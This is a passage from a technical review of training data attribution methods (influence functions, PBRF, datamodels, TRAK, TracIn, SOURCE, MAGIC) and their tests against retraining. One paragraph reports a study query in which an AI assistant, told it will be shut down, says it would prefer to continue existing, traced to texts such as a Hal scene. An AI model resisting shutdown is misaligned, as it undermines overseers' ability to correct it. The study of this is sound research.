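*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong and Mlodozeniec, 2025) found that closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores on a small classification problem. Most of the error came from K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) compared three methods on small language models by retraining on filtered corpora. K-FAC was the most consistent, TrackStar did best on facts, and the identity matrix did worst. Unlike *Better Hessians Matter*,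 it found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction, perhaps because it applied the correction to compressed gradients.

A poor curvature approximation can still produce stable rankings. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* also tried the empirical Fisher matrix, which estimates curvature from the gradients of a limited set of training examples. Rankings based on separate sets of examples had a rank correlation of 0.993. But a matrix built from m gradients can correct at most m directions, and in all the others it behaves like a multiple of the identity. An identity matrix would also give perfectly stable rankings, because it doesn't depend on the examples. The project eventually chose EK-FAC.

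Computing requirements are becoming less of an obstacle. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several gradient-based methods on models of up to 110 billion weights with four GPUs. Each run in this benchmark scored 512 training sequences, so it measured speed and memory use, not the accuracy of the scores for such large models.

### A different counterfactual

Even with an exact inverse, influence functions would still depend on the assumptions that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Many settings of a deep network's weights usually fit the training data equally well, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

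Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out where the estimates part company with leave-one-out retraining. They identified five differences:

- Leave-one-out retraining starts again from the initial weights, while the formula describes movement away from the finished ones.
- Damping holds the weights near their present values.
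- The formula treats training as complete even if it stopped early.
- It extends a derivative in a straight line.
- The solver inverts the matrix only approximately.

For logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single minimum, all five sources of mismatch were small and the formula predicted the results of retraining well. For neural networks, including a small language model, the first three sources accounted for most of the mismatch.

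Those three come from asking a different question, and Bae and colleagues gave it a precise form, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the finished weights, whether or not training had converged. In the notation used above, the PBRF gives the weights that minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ D(zᵢ; θ, θˢ) + ε L(zₘ; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term penalizes any change in the network's predictions on its training data. D is a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance that can be built from any convex loss. For the squared error in the worked example, it is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The middle term changes the weight on one example, and the last term keeps the network's parameters close to their original values. Differentiating the solution at ε = 0 gives the influence formula with G + λI in place of H. *Steering by Influence* describes the modified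 formula as the exact influence for a different object, no longer an approximation to the original influence.

To compare the two questions, Bae and colleagues trained image classifiers, removed 20 randomly chosen training examples one at a time, and measured how the loss on test images changed. The table gives the correlation between these changes and the influence estimates for five networks trained on handwritten digits.

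| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Further training from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The agreement with the PBRF is strong, though rank correlations were lower for some networks, such as 0.52 for LeNet. The retraining figures are harder to interpret because they come from only twenty deletions, and because Mlodozeniec and colleagues' argument about noise between runs applies here too. The table is good evidence that the formula estimates the PBRF, but weaker evidence that influence scores are unrelated to the average effect of retraining.

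This change of question matters when using influence scores to identify a structuring cause. With the usual losses, penalizing changes in the model's predictions amounts to training it on the original inputs with its own predictions as the labels, so what it learned from the other examples stays roughly in place. The PBRF therefore describes a small edit to a finished model, not a model with a different training history. The equivalent for Dretske's rat would be to weaken the trace of one rewarded trial and leave the rest of the rat's habits alone, whereas Dretske's claim was about how the rat would behave if its food had never depended on the light.

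The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) can give a different result from retraining when early learning shapes later learning. Suppose one set of documents taught a model to distinguish singular from plural subjects, and later documents taught it which verbs go with each. Without the first set, the later training might have gone quite differently, but the PBRF leaves the results of that training mostly unchanged. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss effects of this kind, such as the formation of complex circuits or a reorganization of the model's internal representations.

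The influence function formula can score any text, whether or not the model trained on it. Researchers know from their records whether a document was in the training set, and a high score adds only that the document pulls the finished weights in a direction that matters for this output. To conclude that the document helped produce the behavior, one has to assume that its pull on the finished weights reflects what happened during training. That assumption is often plausible, and for logistic regression it is close to a theorem, but in a deep network it needs checking.

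Bae and colleagues defend the PBRF as useful in its own right. Someone looking for mislabeled examples, for instance, doesn't need to know exactly what retraining would do. They also point out that if a network's original training stopped early and it is then trained further without an example, much of the resulting change comes from the extra training. That is a fair objection to checking influence scores this way, but it doesn't apply to retraining from scratch for the original length, which is the comparison relevant to how the example affected the original training. Methods that differentiate through the entire training run, such as Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC, try to estimate the result of that retraining directly.

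### What the scores showed in language models

Grosse and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to large language models. They used four models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights and computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers. They compared their scores with the PBRF on small networks and on the 810-million-weight model. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the much slower iterative method did, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients. They did not compare the scores with the results of retraining, which would have taken too much compute.

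Grosse and colleagues then scanned at least 10 million training sequences for each query. In the best-known query, a user tells an AI assistant that it has to be shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences shared short phrases with this reply, such as "continue existing", but came from passages about colonial bishops and Israeli coalition politics. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. Another highly ranked sequence described a man close to death in a desert. They found this shift from shared wording to shared themes across many queries, and suggested that such role-playing is imitation of similar behavior in the training data.

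The scores don't support giving the Hal passage much of the credit for the reply, even though it makes a memorable explanation. An influence of 1 would mean that one more copy of a sequence in the training data raised the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, making the reply about 2.7 times as likely. In the eight queries with plotted distributions, no sequence reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. If the scores are roughly right, the structuring cause of such a reply is training on a large and varied body of text.

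A training sequence had significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. By this pattern, a text that names a country and then its capital would help a model complete "The capital of France is", while one that names the capital first would contribute almost nothing, even though both texts state the same fact.

The assistant's replies in this study came from a larger, fine-tuned model, while the influence scores came from smaller models that had only gone through pretraining, the initial training on general text. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the results as showing how a response became available for fine-tuning to build on, but the results do not explain why the final assistant gave that response.

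#### Procedures and answers

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to test whether models solve simple mathematical problems by recalling answers. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model they chose 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or linear equations. They scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each question, then searched the 500 most influential for the answer.

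For the 7-billion-weight model, the answer appeared in those 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The answers to many reasoning steps were in the data but did not rank highly. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the data found documents outside the top 500 that contained the result of a step. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, did rank highly for the slope questions. They appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

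A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to slope questions with different numbers. Scores for different factual questions were mostly uncorrelated. When Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with control questions that resembled the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, the correlation mostly disappeared. These results fit Dretske's concern with types of behavior because they suggest that a whole class of outputs has a shared history.

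The sample limits this conclusion. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their 5 million random documents may have included none of the ones that matter most for reasoning, if those are rare enough. They consider this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so clearly relevant. Their analysis also left out the fine-tuning data, although a fine-tuned model wrote the answers.

To check their scores against retraining, they removed documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data according to influence and trained it again. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or by gradient similarity. This supports the method's ability to find documents that matter for accuracy, but it doesn't directly test the claim about procedures in pretraining.

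#### Stating a fact and teaching it

Chang and colleagues avoided the sampling problem because TrackStar stores a compressed gradient for each passage and reuses it for every query. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text and scored all 365 million passages for 5,415 factual prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They also searched a separate collection of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that doesn't use the model. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

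For each method, they measured how often the top ten results included a passage that states the fact. They also ran what they call a tail-patch, in which they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Texts searched | Method | Fact-stating passage in top ten | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
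| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Sentences known to state the fact | n/a | +0.52% |
| Training passages | BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Training passages | TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, which Worledge and colleagues call corroboration. But TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model, and even had more effect than sentences known to state the fact.

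Some of TrackStar's results suggest how a passage can help a model answer correctly without stating the fact. Given a prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly produced "Addis Ababa". The top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have learned nothing about Shumye and based its answer on his name. If so, the answer has a quite different structuring cause from one learned from a biography. Other results were probably errors. For a prompt about the city where Cadillac was formed, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics.

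The tail-patch is a limited test of these explanations. To a first approximation, the effect of one small training step is a product of the passage's gradient and the query's gradient, so the test measures something close to what TrackStar computes. It measures how a passage would change the finished model if the model were trained on it now. The model may have learned a common fact early in training from passages that hardly affect it any longer, and Chang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why passages stating the fact became less common in the results for the most frequent facts. Removing the passages and training again would settle the question, but they judged that impractical for a model of this size.

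## Datamodels and TRAK

A more direct way to learn how behavior depends on training data is to train many networks on random subsets of the dataset, record how each one behaves on the same query, and work out which examples tended to be present when the behavior was stronger. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park et al., 2022) introduced this approach. It takes an enormous number of training runs, and a later method called TRAK is designed to get similar results from far fewer.

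### A regression on which examples were present

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Ilyas and colleagues drew a random half of the training images, trained a network from scratch on that half, and recorded its margin on every test image. The margin is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so it is positive when the network is right. They did this 300,000 times, and each network took about 17 seconds to train on one GPU. Including runs with other fractions of the data and on a second dataset of satellite images, they trained about four million networks.

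The same networks serve for every test image, but each test image needs its own regression. Let w⁽ʲ⁾ be the data weights for the j-th random half, with a 1 for every training image in it and a 0 for the rest, and let f(w⁽ʲ⁾) be the resulting margin on the chosen test image. The datamodel is a linear function β₀ + β · w⁽ʲ⁾, with one coefficient per training image. Fitting it means minimizing

(1/m) Σⱼ (β₀ + β · w⁽ʲ⁾ − f(w⁽ʲ⁾))² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|.

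The second term penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on relatively few training images. Without this penalty, a regression on all 300,000 networks predicted new cases worse than a penalized regression on 10,000.

On held-out random halves of the training set, the predicted margins correlated above 0.99 with the true ones, which Ilyas and colleagues averaged over 100 networks per half. This figure pools all the test images, which raises the correlation because some images are easy whatever the training half. But the relationship also held within the individual images they plotted. They then removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full training set, for example the ones with the largest coefficients. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in the margin, again pooled, was 0.98 for CIFAR-10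 and 0.94 for the satellite images. Datamodels therefore also predicted the effects of targeted deletions well, at least up to 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

Training on random halves of the data also changes the coefficients of redundant examples, such as the earlier documents a and b, either of which was enough to teach a model some fact. Document b is absent from half of these subsets, and in those the model learns the fact only if a is present, so a gets a coefficient of ½ (ignoring the penalty). Document b gets the same coefficient, so the effect of removing both is correctly predicted to be 1.

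The method fails with ten copies. One copy matters only when the other nine are all absent, which happens about once in 512 draws, so the predicted effect of removing all ten is 10/512, or about 0.02, although the true effect is still 1. If each draw were instead a random tenth of the data, each copy would have a coefficient of about 0.39, and the predicted effect would be too high, at 3.9. Ilyas and colleagues likewise found that different fractions suited different kinds of deletion. Because so many training sentences redundantly support verb agreement, researchers would have to include or drop the whole class of sentences together to see its effect.

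### How few images a prediction depends on

Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to estimate how many training images they had to remove before networks misclassified a given test image on average. For each test image, they ranked the training images by datamodel coefficient and retrained networks without the top 10, the top 20, the top 40 and so on. They estimated from these runs how many removals would bring the average margin to zero, added 20% to be safe, and retrained without that larger set. For over 90% of 300 randomly chosen test images, the new networks misclassified the image on average.

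For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer training images (0.5% of the training set) was enough to flip the prediction. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. These numbers are upper bounds, because a smaller set might have done the same. When Ilyas and colleagues picked the candidates by other means, such as influence scores or visual similarity, even the best alternative required removing more than 600 training images per test image to flip a fifth of the predictions.

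This is strong evidence about structuring causes because the final step actually retrains the model. If the linear approximation were poor, the search would have found larger sets or none, but any flipped predictions would still be real. The experiment establishes that a small, specific set of images was necessary for the prediction, given the rest of the data. The set is far from sufficient, since a network trained on those 250 images alone would be a very bad classifier.

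Mislabeling training images flips predictions more easily than removing them does. Giving wrong labels to 35 well-chosen images was enough to flip half of the predictions. But wrong labels teach the network a competing answer, so they can overturn a prediction that has plenty of support in the data. Removal is therefore the better guide to what the original prediction depended on.

### Predictions that depend on a single example

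Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for cases in which one training image makes a large difference to one test image. Measuring this directly, by leaving out each of 50,000 images in turn, would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* they instead trained networks on random 70% subsets, 4,000 of them for CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and 2,000 for ImageNet (which has 1,000). They estimated the influence of training image i on a test image as

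P(correct | i in the training subset) − P(correct | i not in it).

Each network is trained either with or without any particular image, so the same runs can be used to estimate the effect of every image. The number of runs needed for a given precision therefore doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

They selected pairs of images from the same class with an influence of at least 0.15. They also required that the networks had memorized the training image, meaning that leaving it out of training lowered the networks' chance of labeling it correctly by at least 0.25.

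| Dataset | Test images in at least one such pair | Share of the test set | Test images in exactly one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and their images looked very similar but mostly came from different series.

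Feldman and Zhang also removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained 100 times. Accuracy on the test images in those pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-percentage-point drop in accuracy on the whole test set. The networks had apparently learned little from the removed images beyond how to classify the paired test images.

These pairs are the clearest cases of a single example acting as a structuring cause. But the threshold is modest. An influence of 0.15 means that the image shifts the chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points, so many networks would give the same answer with or without it. Each prediction also depended on the thousands of other images from which the network learned to recognize anything.

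In a further experiment, Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and trained 4,000 new last layers on random subsets. Only 38 training images met the memorization threshold, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. Leaving an image out of the last layer's training hardly mattered once the earlier layers had learned from it, which suggests that a single example has its effect mainly in those earlier layers. This supports the point that a structuring explanation of a network has to cover how training built the internal indicators, as well as how it connected them to outputs.

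### TRAK step by step

Training a large language model thousands of times to fit a regression is infeasible. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) designed TRAK (tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel) to work with between a few and about a hundred trained networks. TRAK replaces the network with logistic regression, for which accurate leave-one-out formulas already exist.

Let h(z; θ) be log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the correct answer on example z. The first step treats h as linear in the weights around their final values θ*:

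h(z; θ) ≈ h(z; θ*) + ∇h(z; θ*) · (θ − θ*).

Training this simplified network is a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients ∇h(zᵢ; θ*), one for each training example. The approximation keeps these gradients fixed, so it ignores how they would have changed if removing some data had led the network to develop different internal states. TRAK shares this weakness with influence functions.

The second step compresses each gradient with a random projection, as TrackStar does. In some of the CIFAR-10 experiments, this reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers. A theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that the dot products between gradients stay approximately the same. The compression adds some noise, and the scores no longer show which weights were involved.

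The third step applies a one-step correction, which estimates the result of refitting the logistic regression without example i from a single step of Newton's method. With u for the compressed gradient of the query, uᵢ for that of training example i, and U for the matrix of all the training gradients, the score is

τᵢ = uᵀ (UᵀU)⁻¹ uᵢ · (1 − pᵢ).

The full formula also divides by one minus the example's share of the curvature. This would correct the error in the earlier example of fitting a constant to 2, 4 and 9, where each influence estimate was two thirds of the true change. Park and colleagues left out both the division and a reweighting of the curvature matrix because they found that neither made much difference. That is plausible for one example among tens of thousands.

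The factor 1 − pᵢ shrinks the scores of well-learned examples. If a network gives the correct label of a training image a probability of 0.99, the image's score is multiplied by 0.01, however much the network learned from it earlier. The fourth step helps by averaging the scores over several networks, each trained on a different random subset, so that some of them never saw the image and are less sure of its label. Park and colleagues chose random subsets mainly to deal with duplicated and redundant examples. Averaging also smooths out the differences between random seeds, including whatever was peculiar to any one network.

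Last, TRAK moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. This removes noise when a prediction depends on a few examples, but it could also set the scores of most of the real causes to zero when a prediction depends on many examples that each contribute a little, as verb agreement probably does.

### How well TRAK predicts retraining

TRAK's linear datamodeling score on CIFAR-10 was about 0.36 with 100 networks. Part of the gap to 1 comes from noise in the retrained networks, which would lower even a perfect method's score. Across their experiments, Park and colleagues found that TRAK scored about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. TRAK with 100 networks was also about as good as datamodels with 50,000 at finding small sets of images whose removal flips a prediction.

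Yet the two methods agree only weakly about individual images. Among training images with nonzero datamodel coefficients, the rank correlation between TRAK's scores and those coefficients was 0.26, compared with 0.03 for influence functions. Two sets of scores can therefore predict the effects of random deletions about equally well and still rank individual examples quite differently, so a good LDS is weak evidence for a claim about any one example.

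Park and colleagues also tested TRAK on a language model with 300 million weights, which they fine-tuned on short texts that state facts. As in Chang and colleagues' later work, the word-matching search BM25 was much better than TRAK at finding texts that state a given fact. But Park and colleagues could also retrain the model without selected texts. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy on the facts in question by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's choices and only 12% for the texts labeled in the dataset as stating those facts.

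The last figure is surprising because the model seems to have learned many facts from texts that don't state them. Park and colleagues suggest that it may combine two texts, such as one that says the largest pyramid is in Giza and one that says Giza is in Egypt. It may also learn a pattern, so that a sentence about people from Bulgaria being Bulgarian helps it predict that a person from Korea is Korean. Labeling errors could also explain some of the gap.

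### What a procedure tends to produce

Ilyas and colleagues say explicitly that datamodels describe a class of models, not a specific one. A datamodel coefficient is an average over random seeds and over which other examples were in the training set. Park and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that training data cannot, by definition, explain differences between seeds. That is true of the difference between two networks trained on the same data, but each network would also have turned out a particular way on different data, and the average doesn't show how.

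Suppose that 80% of networks trained on a certain image classify a test picture correctly, compared with 60% of networks trained without it. These averages don't show whether a particular network that trained on the image and classifies the picture correctly would have failed without the image, given the same seed. Including the image must turn failure into success for at least 20% of seeds, and it can do so for at most 40%, because only 40% of networks fail without it. The image was therefore necessary for between a quarter and a half of the networks that succeed with it, and the averages can't narrow this range.

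Averages are the right evidence for a general claim, such as the claim that a certain corpus tends to produce models that give "are" a higher probability than "is" after plural subjects. Datamodels and TRAK show what a learning procedure tends to produce from given data. Their results make some explanations of an individual network more likely than others but don't establish any of them.

### Do different methods pick out the same data?

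In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods that draw on four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on five datasets each, and used every method to score 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

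The methods clustered largely by the information they used. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy consistently exceeded 75% only for methods in the same group. Across groups, it exceeded 65% only between word-matching and embedding methods.

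Within the gradient group, simple gradient similarity and influence functions predicted each other's pairwise choices well, although their overall rankings had almost no correlation. Schoenegger and Roth take such results as a sign that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking. However, their test fits a separate regression for each query, and the regression can reverse the order, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would count as predicting each other perfectly. Explaining behavior requires knowing the direction, because it separates the documents that encouraged an output from those that discouraged it.

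They suggest that the groups capture different notions of influence and that a full account may need several of them. This seems too generous for structuring causes, because retraining determines the right answer. If two methods disagree about the effect of removing a document, at least one is wrong. Their comparison can't show which, because they compared the 12 methods only with one another. Neither datamodels nor TRAK was included.

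Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that tests how useful attribution methods are for three tasks: selecting good training data, finding toxic examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three. For the toxicity task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. LESS, a gradient method, scored 0.70 out of 1 at finding them with a model of about a billion weights, but 0.48 when the harmless data included polite refusals of toxic requests. The score for WildGuard, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, went from 0.83 to 0.82. Refusals probably do affect how a model answers toxic requests, but by making toxic answers less likely, so ranking them among the causes of a toxic answer is still a mistake.

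Gradient methods did better at tracing facts after Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training texts so that matching words no longer revealed which texts were relevant. With the same model, gradient similarity found 58% of the relevant texts in its top 50 results, while BM25 found 24%.

TRAK's place in these rankings is unknown because Jiao and colleagues did not report results for it. In 2026, Liu and colleagues also left it out when they compared several methods with leave-one-out retraining of language models. Park and colleagues tested TRAK on models with up to 300 million weights, while the largest model in Liu and colleagues' comparison had about 7 billion.

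## Methods that follow the training run step by step

Influence functions are calculated from a model's final weights, so they can't show when in training an example had its effect. Several other methods use the sequence of weights, batches and step sizes from the training run. These methods come closest to identifying what Dretske meant by a structuring cause, because they analyze the history of one particular learner.

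### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed TracIn, the simplest of these methods. Suppose a model trains on one example at a time. Each step on an example z slightly raises or lowers the loss on a query q. TracIn's score for z is the total fall in that loss over all the steps that used z. Because each step uses one example, the scores of all the examples add up exactly to the fall in the query's loss between the start and end of training.

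Measuring these changes directly would mean choosing the queries before training. For small steps, a product of two gradients gives nearly the same answer:

TracIn(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z; θₜ) · ∇L(q; θₜ),

where the sum runs over the steps t that used z. On a small network for handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between this approximation and the actual change in loss at each step.

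The formula still requires the weights at every step, so the practical version, TracInCP, uses only a few checkpoints and their step sizes. It treats the training example z as if the model had trained on it once at each checkpoint. Scores from a checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did, because gradients become small once the loss levels off.

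Garima and colleagues tested TracInCP by giving wrong labels to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranking every image by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. The result is useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't test whether the scores predict how the model would change if it were retrained without an image.

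A simple example suggests that they often won't. A model that always predicts a single number c starts at c = 0 and is trained on 9, then 2, then 4. With a step size of ½, each step moves c halfway toward the example, so c goes to 4.5, then 3.25, then 3.625. If training skips the 9, c ends at 2.5.

| Example, in order of use | Change in c at that step | Effect on the final c (found by skipping the step) |
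|---|---|---|
| 9 | +4.5 | +1.125 |
| 2 | −1.25 | −0.625 |
| 4 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Total | 3.625 | 0.875 |

The middle column shows what TracIn would report if the measured behavior were c itself. Its entries add up to the final value of c, as they should, but the entry for the 9 is four times the effect that skipping the 9 would have, because later steps undid three quarters of what the 9 had done. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the difference in general terms: TracIn holds the training set fixed and follows the model through time, while the methods before it define influence by changes to the training set.

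Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage when the data contain copies, because the leave-one-out effect of each copy can be zero. Step-by-step TracIn can also distinguish two copies of a document when the model learned mostly from the first, but TracInCP can't, because identical documents have identical gradients at every checkpoint. Garima and colleagues consider it an improvement to ignore the order of the examples, because another run would use a different order. But ignoring the order discards part of the history of how this particular model came to behave as it does.

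### Carrying a change to the end of the run

Filling in the last column of the table without skipping any steps requires working out how later training alters the effect of an earlier step. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) does this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain form of training in which every step follows the gradient of a random batch. The paper compares the original run with a hypothetical second run that has the same initial weights and the same batches, except that one example adds nothing to its batch's gradient. The difference in weights between the two runs is called the example's SGD-influence.

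Let δₜ be the gap between the two runs after t steps. If the example appears once, at step s, in a batch of b examples, the gap starts as (ηₛ/b)∇L(z; θₛ). From then on both runs train on the same batches, but at slightly different weights, so their gradients differ by about Hₜδₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's loss. This gives

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηₜHₜ) δₜ.

The gap at the end of training is the initial gap multiplied by one such factor for every remaining step. In the example with the 9, the curvature is 1 and the step size is ½, so each factor is ½ and the two later steps reduce the gap from 4.5 to 1.125. If the 9 had come last, its effect would have been 3.25, with no later steps to reduce it. The influence function formula has no such factors, so the order of the examples affects its result only through the final weights.

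The factors shrink the gap where the loss curves upward, so later training partly erases the example's effect, but they enlarge it where the loss curves downward, so a small early difference can grow.

Hara and colleagues calculate the product backward, starting from the gradient of the query and applying the factors from the last step to the first. This gives the scores of all the training examples in one sweep. The sweep requires a record of the batch's examples, the step size and the weights at every step. For a model with a billion weights and 100,000 steps, the weights alone would take up about 400 terabytes at four bytes each.

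They checked the estimates on training sets of 200 examples, small enough to rerun training once without each example, and reported accurate results for logistic regression and a tiny neural network. They also proved that, for a well-behaved convex loss, the limit on the error depends only on how the example's initial effect shrinks over the later steps. For neural networks, the limit grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. This is a worst case, but it is a reason to worry about the accuracy of the estimates on long runs.

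### SOURCE

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced SOURCE, which needs far less than a complete record of the training run. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and assumes that curvature and gradients are statistically stable within each one. This assumption lets researchers replace a product of thousands of different factors with a power of a single average factor, which they can estimate from a few checkpoints.

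This simplification also shows how TracIn and influence functions are related. Suppose an example gives the weights a small push at each of K steps, in a direction where the curvature is h. Adding up the pushes, each reduced by the steps that follow it, gives a total movement proportional to

[1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ] / h.

With η = 0.01 and K = 1,000, a steep direction with h = 1 gives almost exactly 1/h, the inverse curvature that an influence function uses. A nearly flat direction with h = 0.0001 gives about 10, or ηK, the plain sum that TracIn uses. The inverse curvature in that flat direction is 10,000, but 1,000 steps are too few to move that far, so an influence function without damping would overstate the example's effect there by a factor of about 1,000.

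SOURCE estimates the average effect of removing an example over possible training runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* justifies averaging on the grounds that the effect in any single run "may be noisy and idiosyncratic". SOURCE can account for the stage of training at which an example appeared, but not for what happened at a particular step.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom took the opposite approach with MAGIC, which fixes the model's initial weights and the data order, then calculates the exact derivative of the behavior with respect to the weight on each training example. This derivative is called a metagradient because it is taken back through the whole training process.

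Let sₜ be everything that training carries from one step to the next, including the weights and any running averages that the optimizer keeps, and let hₜ be the update that turns sₜ into sₜ₊₁. The calculation starts at the end of the run with Δ_T, the gradient of the behavior φ with respect to the final state. It then reloads each earlier step in turn and computes

βₜ = (∂hₜ/∂w)ᵀ Δₜ₊₁ and Δₜ = (∂hₜ/∂sₜ)ᵀ Δₜ₊₁.

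Here βₜ is the part of each example's influence that arises at step t, and Δₜ is the sensitivity of the final behavior to the training state at that step. The βₜ sum to the metagradient. The predicted value of φ after removing some examples is its original value minus their entries in the metagradient.

For plain SGD, ∂hₜ/∂sₜ is I − ηₜHₜ, so this is the same backward sweep Hara and colleagues used. MAGIC extends it to other optimizers. It also avoids storing the enormous record by saving only a few states and recomputing the rest. In practice, computing one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

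Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC's predictions with the results of retraining after removing random 1% subsets of the data. They scored the predictions with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a rank correlation between predicted and actual results. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96, while the best earlier methods scored 0.25. For the removal of fine-tuning data from Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions also had the right size, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. They became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%, because a derivative is reliable only for small changes to the original dataset.

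The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 is partly due to the test, which required predicting the result of training with one particular seed. The earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions, were not designed to predict that. But MAGIC's score is strong evidence that the training data's effect on a single run can be predictable in detail, at least when the run is short and the change to the data is small.

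#### Smooth training

A training procedure is smooth if a small change to the data weights changes the metagradient only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth, and for those even an exact derivative poorly predicts the effect of removing an example. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore restrict MAGIC to smooth procedures.

Making a training procedure smooth can require changing it. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. The slope of a square root becomes infinite at zero, so researchers add a small constant under the root, which has to suit the model. In *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), a constant of zero produced scores that were not finite numbers and 0.000001 worked well, but at 0.0001 the model could no longer learn arithmetic.

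Another remedy, from Ilyas and Engstrom, is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. But the earliest data then get no scores, even though they may have shaped everything the model learned afterward.

#### Explaining many outputs at once

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every query, so explaining 500 outputs takes 500 passes. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced this computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass on a weighted sum of queries gives the same weighted sum of their scores. The researchers estimated each query's scores from a limited number of such sums, paired with forward passes through training.

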